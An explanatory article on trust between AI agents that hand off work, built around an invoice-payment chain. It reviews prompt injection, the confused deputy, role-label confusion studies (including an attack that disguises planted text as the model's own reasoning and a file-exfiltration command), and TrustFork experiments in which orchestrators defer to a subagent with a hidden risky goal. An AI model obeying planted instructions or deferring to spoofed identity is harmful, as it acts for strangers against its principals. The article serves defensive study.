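# Trust and authentication between AI agents that pass work to one another

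## What happens when one AI agent hands work to another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a bank's payment service. Companies increasingly divide one job among several agents. An orchestrator splits the job and assigns the parts to subagents. A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes a task, a result or an approval to another. At every handoff, the receiving agent gets text that another program wrote and must decide whether to act on it, question it or reject it. Engineers discuss this decision as a matter of trust. Authentication, which means establishing who sent a message, is only one part of it.

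A company might pay its suppliers through three agents. A reader agent opens a supplier's invoice and picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. A checker agent compares those details with the company's orders and approves or rejects the payment. A payer agent sends the money. The company's finance director set up the chain and is its principal, the person whose instructions the agents should follow. The supplier is not a principal, although it wrote the first text that enters the chain.

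### What the next agent sees

The reader works from the invoice, which comes with a role label, a marker showing the model that the text came from a tool and not from the user. The checker never opens the invoice and receives only a name, a sum and an account number from the reader. Nothing shows which of these details the reader copied from the invoice, which it looked up in the company's own records and which it got wrong. To the payer, which receives only the checker's approval, an account number that a stranger typed last week looks the same as one that the finance department entered years ago. The chain has lost the information's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it.

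Current products deliberately leave out context when one agent hands work to another. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build agents on Claude models, lists what an ordinary subagent starts with: its own standing instructions, the task as the parent agent worded it, its tool definitions and usually a file of project instructions. It does not get the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions, and only its final message returns to the parent. This lets a research subagent read dozens of files without filling up the parent's limited working memory, but the parent cannot check the summary against those files unless it opens them itself.

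OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes a developer kit that makes the opposite choice. The next agent takes over the conversation and sees all of it unless the developer installs a filter. A checker built this way could see the invoice and trace each figure to its source, but it would also read anything a fraudster had hidden there. A checker that gets only a summary avoids most of that raw text and has to rely on the agent that read the invoice. Neither arrangement is clearly safer in general.

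Software can make handoffs safer to some extent. Recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code, the program that runs these subagents, scan each subagent's final message before the parent reads it. The scan disarms text that imitates the start of a new speaker's turn or a tag that only the surrounding software should produce, and it adds a warning line for some patterns. It never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote, so a wrong account number in an ordinary sentence would reach the parent unchanged.

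### A tree of agents with the same tools

OpenAI's documentation describes in detail how agents work together in its multi-agent interface, offered in beta in 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. A developer sends one request, and the main agent, named /root, can create subagents, which can create their own. Each agent's name shows its place in the tree, so /root/reviewer/tester is a child of /root/reviewer. By default, three subagents can be active at once, but OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or the total number of agents. Each message between agents has a short header giving its type, recipient and sender, followed by the text. The header has no field for what the sender had been reading when it wrote the message. A subagent's final answer goes directly to its parent.

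Every agent in the tree can use all the tools that the developer configured for the request. In its automatic instructions, OpenAI tells each agent that its teammates are equally capable and have the same tools. If the company built its invoice chain this way and included a payment tool, the reader agent, which is the most exposed to strangers' documents, could call that tool itself.

The developer can stop this. When an agent calls a function that the developer defined, the developer's application has to run it, and the call includes the name of the agent that made it. With a few lines of code, the application could refuse payment calls from any agent except the payer. It could not inspect the conversation that led to the call, because messages between agents reach it encrypted, with only the author and recipient readable. Anthropic's kit lets the developer give each subagent its own list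 of tools, but a subagent without a list inherits every tool available to subagents.

Agents also work across company boundaries, and two open standards cover most of that traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets independent agents from any developer find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. Both are in wide use. The MCP developer kits have more than 400 million monthly downloads, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations back A2A, which Google launched in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026.

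Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, show how the protocols divide the work, using the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's stock system through MCP and negotiates price and delivery with suppliers' agents through A2A. Separate protocols handle the checkout and the proof that someone authorized the purchase. A supplier's agent may draw on private information and call several tools of its own, and the restaurant's agent doesn't need to see any of this. That makes A2A practical between firms that won't open their systems to each other, but the receiver also has even less information about the origin of a message than the checker has about the invoice.

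Neither standard specifies what an agent should believe. The Model Context Protocol specification states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, and leaves consent and access controls to the people who build on it.

### Position, claim and proof

Here, an agent "believes" a message when it acts as though the message were true. It can do so for quite different reasons.

One basis for trust is the sender's position. The checker uses the reader's figures because the reader comes before it. In OpenAI's tree, a parent has a natural reason to use a final answer, because it is the result of a task the parent assigned. Relying on position is often sensible, since passing work along would save no effort if every agent repeated all the earlier work. But position shows only that a message came from the expected place.

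An agent can also rely on the sender's claims about itself. A2A agents publish agent cards that describe their name, abilities and address. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls these cards "fundamentally self-claims" and raises the question of who vouches for their accuracy.

Proof is evidence that ordinary code can check outside the language model. The usual example is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify. If the payer's model reads a sentence saying that a signature is valid, that sentence is just another claim, because anyone could have written it. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites earlier work by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues on the limits of relying solely on a language model for security procedures, and concludes that trust mechanisms should run independently of the model.

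Hu and Rong, whose taxonomy *Trust Without Trusting* also cites, give a longer list of six bases of trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and uses "trust" for the private threshold that a delegating agent sets for a particular task. An agent with a good record can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. It can also inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk work, so a thousand correctly approved small invoices are weak evidence of how a checker would handle a very large one.

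### Four questions inside the word "trust"

Someone who calls a message trustworthy may mean any of four things: that it came from the stated sender, that nobody altered it, that the sender is allowed to make the request, or that its contents are true. A message can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, suppose the payer receives an approval to send $48,000 to a supplier of steel parts.

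The checker sent the approval over a connection it had logged in to with its own credentials, so the payer can identify the sender. The payer cannot yet confirm that the text is unchanged. If approvals wait in a shared queue, another program with access to the queue could change the account number in the meantime.

A digital signature over the whole text would expose such a change, because the signature stops matching if even one digit differs. A valid signature shows that the payer has the checker's exact words, but not that the checker was allowed to write them. Perhaps the finance director allowed it to approve payments up to $10,000 and reserved anything larger for a person. Authorization, meaning whether a sender may have a given action carried out, depends on a rule that someone at the company made.

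If the checker's limit is raised to $50,000, the first three answers are all favorable, but the money can still go to a thief. This happens if a forged invoice carries the thief's account number, the reader copies it correctly, and the checker compares the amount with the order but doesn't check the account. Each agent is the one it appears to be and stays within its authority. To find the error, somebody has to consult a source independent of the invoice, such as the account number already on file or a phone call to the supplier. Conversely, the reader may truthfully report that the company owes the money but have no right to order the payment.

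Most available technology answers one or two of these questions. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that website security certificates authenticate domains, "not conduct". Jones and Blount describe signed agent cards, which let a client verify that nobody has changed an agent's published description. An agent that overstated its abilities in the original card would still pass that check.

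### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

An invoice can contain instructions as well as false statements such as a forged account number. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that an agent reads, so that it obeys someone who is not its principal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user and enters the instructions personally. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a document, web page or other resource that the model will process later. An employee who uses the reader agent's own chat window to try to persuade it to break its rules is attempting the direct form. A fraudster who hides text for the agent inside an invoice is attempting the indirect form, and doesn't need an account on the company's systems, only a way to get the invoice opened.

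NIST attributes much of the weakness to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, considers the comparison dangerous. Programmers can fix SQL injection by making the database treat user input strictly as data. A language model cannot enforce that boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and developers who expect one will build the wrong defenses.

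The phrase "confused deputy" goes back to an incident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

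Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. He found no line of code to blame, since the part that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the new permission. Programming the compiler to reject certain file names would not have worked, because other files were also sensitive and some customers had good reason to write in that directory. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler.

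A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The operating system got the third of the four questions wrong because it checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when the request came from the customer. The same mistake can happen with the payer agent. The bank confirms that the payer may send money, but whoever wrote the invoice chose the account.

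Hardy's compiler did only what its programmers had written, so outside text could change which file it wrote to but could not give it a new task. Outside text can do both to a language model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' use of tools to "principal trust inversion", roughly the mistake of giving outside text a principal's authority. One person classified all the papers, so the finding of a single cause may partly reflect the categories used, but the diagnosis closely matches Hardy's. David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make successful attacks less likely and limit the damage. A language model may therefore, in David C's view, be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

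## How does a language model tell who is speaking?

To refuse an order from a stranger, a language model has to distinguish the stranger's text from its principal's. It has little evidence for telling them apart. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that everything reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, the words and fragments of words that it reads and writes. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a web page, a message from another agent and the model's own earlier reasoning are all in the same sequence.

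Role labels divide the stream of tokens that a model reads. Ye and colleagues work with five standard labels: system for standing instructions, user for requests, tool for material that a tool returned, assistant for the model's replies, and a fifth for the model's private reasoning. The labels began as a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. To get an answer, people typed speakers' names into the prompt. Developers later replaced those names with markers that software inserts and users do not control. The markers are still tokens in the stream, so a model has to learn in training to treat text after a tool label differently from text after a user label.

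None of the five labels means "another agent", so the developer has to choose one. The reader's report on an invoice can reach the checker as a tool result, as a user message or as a stored memory inside the system instructions. If the checker takes over the reader's whole conversation, the reader's words can appear under the assistant label, as though the checker had written them. Some models have fewer labels. Gemma-3, a family of open models from Google, has no tool label, as Chen, Su and colleagues note in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). A label also covers a whole message, so it cannot mark which parts of the reader's report came from the invoice.

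### What the labels are supposed to mean

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the best-known rule for ranking the labels, which is to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. System text outranks user text, and user text outranks tool output. The model may use information in tool output but should never follow instructions in it. A reader agent that followed this rule perfectly would take the amount and account number from an invoice and ignore any instructions in it, however a fraudster had phrased them.

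*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so an orchestrator that sends instructions to its subagents is acting as their operator or user. When the subagents report back, the orchestrator should treat their reports as "conversational inputs", a category that includes documents and search results, and treat any instructions in them as information. Claude should be courteous to an agent that represents someone else, for instance in a negotiation, but it need not follow that agent's instructions and may become suspicious if the agent shows ill intent.

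These rules fit a tree of agents well, because authority passes down the tree and information passes up. They fit the invoice chain less neatly, because the checker is neither above nor below the payer. The authority of the checker's approval therefore depends on a seemingly minor programming choice. If the developer's software delivers the approval as a user message, the checker is in the user's position and the payer should normally do as it asks. If the software delivers it as a tool result, the payer should treat it as information to weigh against its standing instructions.

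A relayed approval adds a difficulty, because the sender claims to speak for somebody more senior. The constitution covers a close parallel, in which text in the user's turn claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic. Unless that claim is verified, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be wary of giving the text more than a user's level of trust. They allow less wariness when the text asks for more caution, since Claude would accept that request from the user anyway. By the same reasoning, if the checker says that the finance director has approved a $48,000 payment, the payer has only a report of an approval and should trust it no more than it trusts the checker. If the checker says that the director wants the payment held, the payer could reasonably hold it, because it could do so at the checker's own request. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that roles can be ambiguous in systems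 with many agents, and expect to give more detailed guidance later.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defines the document's core, the chain of command, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.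 Relayed approvals can easily be difficult cases, since a legitimate sender may cite doubtful authority.

Both companies admit that their models fall short of the behavior they intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version before the reorganization, said that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. To measure the shortfall, OpenAI gives an automated grader the Spec, a conversation and a rubric, and the grader scores the model's response from 1 to 7. A good score shows that the model responded properly to that prompt, though not necessarily because it had correctly identified the speaker.

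### Measuring the perceived speaker

A model might resist a planted instruction because it registers that the text came from a tool, in which case the phrasing should not matter. Or it might recognize a pattern from similar attacks in its training, in which case a new phrasing could get through. The outward behavior is the same, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the models.

The researchers took non-conversational web text and put the same passages under each of the five role labels. They ran the passages through a model and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. At every layer they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state alone. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the label's own effect on the hidden state, and not, for example, that users tend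 to ask questions or that tools tend to return data.

For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, the probe assigns a probability to each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role the token's Userness:

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

They define Toolness and the scores for the other roles in the same way.

The first trial ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels in place, the probe gave the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the replies. The probe had never seen a conversation before, so this was a good sign. The researchers then removed every label, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% and its Userness was only 2%. The probe was responding to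 how the text sounded, even though it had learned only labels.

A second trial more closely resembled an agent reading a stranger's document. The researchers sampled 200 real conversations from two public collections and moved the users' text under the tool label. Across four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88% and Toolness never exceeded 20%, whereas models that relied on the label should have scored about zero and 100%. Deeper layers did not correct the error. This suggests that a model would interpret a sentence in an invoice that reads like a request from the finance director mainly as a user's request, even though the software had labeled it correctly.

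Position in the text has a similar effect on system instructions. The score for the system role fell steadily as text got further from the start, and inserting new system labels made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an older finding that system instructions lose priority as they get longer. A model may therefore give a payment limit near the end of a very long set of instructions less priority than its author expects.

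The researchers then tested whether the scores predict what an agent does. They asked an agent to summarize web pages containing a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, which made the command register as more or less like a user's. They measured the Userness of the command alone and recorded whether the agent sent the file. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between. Variants that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by Userness. In the terms of the invoice chain, a claim about the sender had partly replaced the label.

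### Does the perceived speaker cause the obedience?

The rise from 2% to 70% shows that perceived role predicts obedience, but the link could still be a by-product of the wording. Text that makes a command resemble a user's request may also make the command clearer or more prominent, and either could raise both Userness and the success rate. Ye and colleagues partly ruled this out by checking that Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role that each variant claimed.

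The paper's better evidence comes from rewording the text planted in a new attack, which passes off outside text as the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that resisted nearly all standard attacks. The researchers then had another model rephrase the planted text, keeping its argument but removing the style typical of the target model's reasoning. Success fell from 61% to 10%, and the average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. The merit of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd arguments worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

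The researchers changed the style and left the argument alone, so their experiment supports the conclusion that style affects both the perceived role and the success of the attack. It is less certain that the perceived role itself affects success, because the rewriting could have weakened the attack in another way. A decisive test would change the perceived role inside the model without changing the text.

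The choice of models also limits the result. Probing requires access to hidden states, which companies do not provide for their closed models. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Four of the six models they attacked were closed (o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5). Removing the style had a consistent effect on all six, which suggests a common weakness, but the researchers could not use probes to confirm the mechanism in the closed models. All six are older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

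The experiments support the claim that the label is one clue among several, and that style usually outweighs it when the two conflict. They do not support the paper's strongest statement, that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. If the labels left no trace there, the probes could not have learned to distinguish identical passages under different labels. Toolness also rose somewhat, to between 9% and 20%, when user text moved under the tool label. And a linear probe reads only one pattern in the hidden states, so a model might hold a separate record of the label that the probe misses.

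A low failure rate on known attacks is not strong evidence that an agent respects its labels either. When the researchers tried a standard planted command on agents, it worked at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. They attribute the low rates to memorized attack patterns. This explanation has some support, because human testers who keep adapting their attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

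### The same mistake under another label

In the experiments on role confusion, the style of the text conflicts with its label. Chen and colleagues removed this conflict by changing only the label on identical text, and the label made a large difference.

Their study concerns mistakes instead of commands. They planted a wrong statement, such as an incorrect multiplication, in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they added a copy of the statement as a user message, as a calculator's output under the tool label, or as a memory in the system instructions. They used a cryptographic hash to confirm that the copies were identical. They tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and subject with 30 problems each. The table shows, for each of five models, the share of arithmetic problems in which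 it explicitly rejected the mistake.

| Model | Own reasoning only | Copy as user message | Copy as tool result | Copy as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

The best outside label produced a statistically significant improvement of 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of the 12 combinations. Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail to catch their own errors largely because of labeling rather than a lack of ability.

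The first column is not fully comparable with the others, because there the mistake appears once, deep in the reasoning, while in the others it appears again in a separate message just before the audit. Repetition alone might draw attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-72B by setting the copy apart with brackets or other markers that named no role. The separation accounted for part of the gain, and the role label added more. The outside labels can also be compared with one another, since all of them involve a second copy. Llama-3.3-70B rejected the mistake in 87% of problems when it was labeled as coming from memory and in 3% when it was labeled as coming from a calculator, possibly because a calculator is usually right about multiplication.

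Counting only open rejections of a mistake is also a strict measure, because the models often worked out the correct answer without mentioning the wrong step. Relabeling therefore did more to expose errors than to improve final answers. Exposing errors still matters in a chain of agents, because a checker that silently corrects the reader's arithmetic does not warn the payer or the people who maintain the system.

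*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) comes close to the decisive test that the role confusion experiments lack. It attributed the same errors either to the user or to the model. When the errors were attributed to the model, 14 models without a reasoning stage failed to correct 64.5% of those they could correct when attributed to the user. The study then found a direction in the models' hidden states that corresponds to the speaker's role, and pushing the hidden states along it switched correction on. Perceived role can therefore change behavior, at least for self-correction. The same may not hold for obeying planted commands, but the result makes role confusion a more credible explanation for it. The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the researchers inserted, so it is weak evidence of how often models overlook mistakes in everyday use. For errors that the models made themselves, the study could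 establish only that they had the knowledge to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8%.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a more recent study, found much weaker effects. It told models that a fixed answer was either their own or another model's. Calling it their own raised their average rating of its reliability by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the main comparison, the models corrected every wrong answer under both descriptions, which left no room for a difference to appear. The study also told models in words who wrote the answer, while Chen and colleagues moved the text between role labels. A small shift in ratings could still change which answers a checker approves if it uses a fixed threshold.

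Developers therefore face a tradeoff in how they label the reader's report. Putting it in a user message might make the checker more likely to challenge a wrong figure, as it did for most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested. But it would also give the report a user's authority, so an instruction copied from the invoice would carry the same weight as a user's command. Labeling the report as tool output avoids this, but may make a model like Llama-3.3-70B less likely to question the figures. Extra wording can undo the benefit of any label. By default, the models in the study adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3% of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed that resistance.

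Agents that exchange internal states instead of text can also confuse one speaker with another. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) gave two linked models separate records, each with its own assigned priority, and asked the receiving model by name what its record contained. Without the link, both models tested as receivers always answered correctly. With a strong link, one of them, a Llama model, gave its own priority in only 27.7% of answers.

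### Can training give the labels more force?

These experiments don't show that the weakness is permanent. The labels leave a trace in the hidden states, which later training could strengthen. *Self-Correction Bench* traced the blind spot it found to training and reduced it by adding examples of error correction to the training data. Other researchers have tried to strengthen the labels by repeating the source throughout the text, by adding a signal for the source to each token's internal representation, or by training models to prefer the principal's instructions over planted ones.

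Wang and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, found that a model trained to separate roles may learn where each kind of text usually appears instead of what its label means. A checker trained this way could work well while invoices stay in the same place in its input, then fail when a developer rearranges the messages.

Training on more examples of attacks has a different drawback. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that cannot identify the speaker has to treat the request itself as suspect, whoever made it. A payment agent trained to resist every change of bank account will also resist the finance director's genuine instruction to update one. The model then acts on its own view of what looks dangerous instead of following the person in charge.

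Researchers could use the probes to tell the two kinds of improvement apart. After a new round of training, they could again put user-like text under the tool label, using styles that the training did not include. If Toolness rose from below 20% to near 100%, the model would be relying more on the label. If known attacks succeeded less often but Toolness did not rise, the model might only have memorized more of those attacks.

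## Do agents defer to claimed identity, rank or prior approval?

A model that always recognized the speaker would still have to decide how much to trust the speaker. Agents often base this decision on a description, such as a name, a job title, or a note that someone has already approved the work. An orchestrator choosing a subagent may see which company's model each candidate runs on and whether it is a "frontier" model or a cheaper one. These descriptions are usually plain text, and an attacker who spoofs an agent card can write them too.

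*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions influence which agents get to act. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator a computer task, such as freeing disk space, and four subagents to do the work. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so a subagent it has authorized must make every change. Three of the subagents serve the user. The fourth has a private risky goal: ignoring dangers, carrying out an attack hidden in the task's materials, or gaining control of important work.

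The researchers choose what the orchestrator sees about each subagent independently of which model the subagent actually runs. They can hide the subagents' identities, show the true ones or show false ones. To show false ones, they swap two subagents' model names, swap the "frontier" and "cheaper" labels, or reverse the labels that say whether a subagent's model comes from the same family as the orchestrator's. Depending on the task, the orchestrator must consult at least one subagent, exactly two or all four.

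Mao and colleagues ran 1,890 tasks, 63 for each of 30 risk scenarios, on 16 agent systems. Each system combined one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw or Pi), the programs that run agents and carry their messages. Of 30,240 attempts, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted the required number of subagents. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the records.

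### From a label to an action

In the eight OpenCode systems, reversing the family labels made the orchestrator almost three times as likely to obtain the risky response. The effect was smaller at the later stages.

| Share of tasks in which... | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
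| its response became the main basis for the decision | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| its response governed what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The second row starts higher than the first, presumably because a subagent with a risky goal does not always give a risky answer. Swapping two subagents' model names shifted work toward the risky subagent by almost as much, from 64.2% of tasks to 79.1%. Reversing the frontier and cheaper labels mainly changed the order in which the orchestrator consulted subagents. The orchestrator consulted the risky subagent first in 33.9% of tasks, up from 12.3%, but still consulted an average of 2.58 subagents.

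Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone, but their design does not fully support that. Each scenario has 63 tasks, just enough to cover every combination of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three consultation rules. The study also uses four mixes of models for the subagents, so it cannot test every mix with every combination. In the paper's paired examples, the mix changes along with the label, so part of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% may come from different models.

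In the most quoted result, the orchestrator still adopted or carried out the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent's evidence contradicted it, ranging from 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 systems. The average weights all systems equally, even those that met few contradictions. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the valid runs, so the 72.0% seems to describe an uncommon situation. That rarity may also help explain why Kimi-K2.6, which had the 100.0% rate, was among the systems with the least harm at the end.

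Asking more subagents gave only limited protection. When the orchestrator consulted all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Compared with free choice, consulting all four cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only five percentage points. Evidence contradicting the risky response rose from 16.2% to 35.2% of tasks, but evidence supporting it also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%.

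The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterward. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

### The same content under another name

Other studies isolate the effect of a name better by holding the content fixed. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with the same substance but different source names. A model that judged only the content would choose each source about equally often, but several models strongly and consistently favored certain sources. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

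The researchers then had models choose one of three articles about each of 3,855 real news events. The articles came from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Showing the sources changed the choices substantially, and swapping the source names between articles shifted them again. Telling the models not to favor any source did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. A developer who tells a checker to ignore the sender's name should therefore not assume that it will. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, an instruction that named something to look for did work. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to prioritize price, compared with 48.4% without that instruction.

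Khan and colleagues studied well-known brands, but agents in a company's chain usually have no public reputation. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that the label "another agent" can be enough to make an agent defer. In their debates, five agents answered a question, each read one other agent's answer, and all answered again. All five ran the same model, so none was generally more capable than the others.

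The study looks at cases where an agent and its peer disagree. Conformity is the probability that the agent switches to the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy is the probability that it keeps its own. Choi and colleagues model the difference between them as follows:

Conformity − obstinacy = [(*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / *B*

Here *b* is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who wrote it, and *B* is the total weight over all possible answers. The first difference reflects the agent's beliefs and the second reflects identity. If the prompt no longer shows who wrote each answer, the two *w* terms should be equal. Because the agents are identical, the differences in belief should also cancel on average, leaving a gap near zero.

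The results largely matched this prediction. With 32-billion-parameter Qwen agents answering medical questions, conformity was 80.0% and obstinacy 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without the labels, the gap fell to 2.4 points. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 and toward their own in two. But the anonymous version also randomized the order of the two answers, while the standard version always showed the peer's answer last, so some of the difference may come from answer order.

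Hiding the labels left overall accuracy largely unchanged, but agents switched to a peer's answer less often. In the Qwen example, they switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, and from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one only 14.9% less often.

Rank also influences agents, but agreement among peers influences them more. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer 2,500 questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. When the peers disagreed with each other, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6%. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer and none had a title, it rose to 62.9%. Unanimous peers had a much smaller effect when they were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the models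 corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

The peers gave no reasons, and the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the asymmetry. The models also varied widely. When six peers gave wrong answers, Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5%.

### Hiding labels, proving them or checking first

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies in TrustFork. The first hid the identity labels and removed model names from the subagents' replies. The second, attestation, checked that each subagent ran the listed provider's model and blocked any mismatch. The third blocked every action that would change the computer's state until the subagent completed a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

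The table shows terminal harm, a score from 0 to 100 for how unsafe the computer was at the end of a run. It measures severity, not the share of runs that ended badly.

| Harness | No remedy | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm was higher with attestation in all three harnesses, by 6.5, 0.2 and 2.8 points. Attestation could not have exposed the risky subagent, because that subagent ran the model on the list. The danger came from its private goal, which attestation did not check. Mao and colleagues argue that attestation increased harm because it kept the label and made it more credible. An orchestrator that already favored a model's name could mistake proof that the name was accurate for proof that the advice was safe.

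That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Under Pi, attestation improved six of the other seven measures, including awareness of security risks, and left the seventh unchanged, which counts against the idea that it simply made the orchestrator more gullible. The researchers also tried the remedies with only one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, and relied on the model judge for the scores. On a sample of 96 runs from the wider study, the judge's harm scores agreed reasonably well with experts' (a weighted kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives no margins of error, and a rise of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that attestation did not reduce harm.

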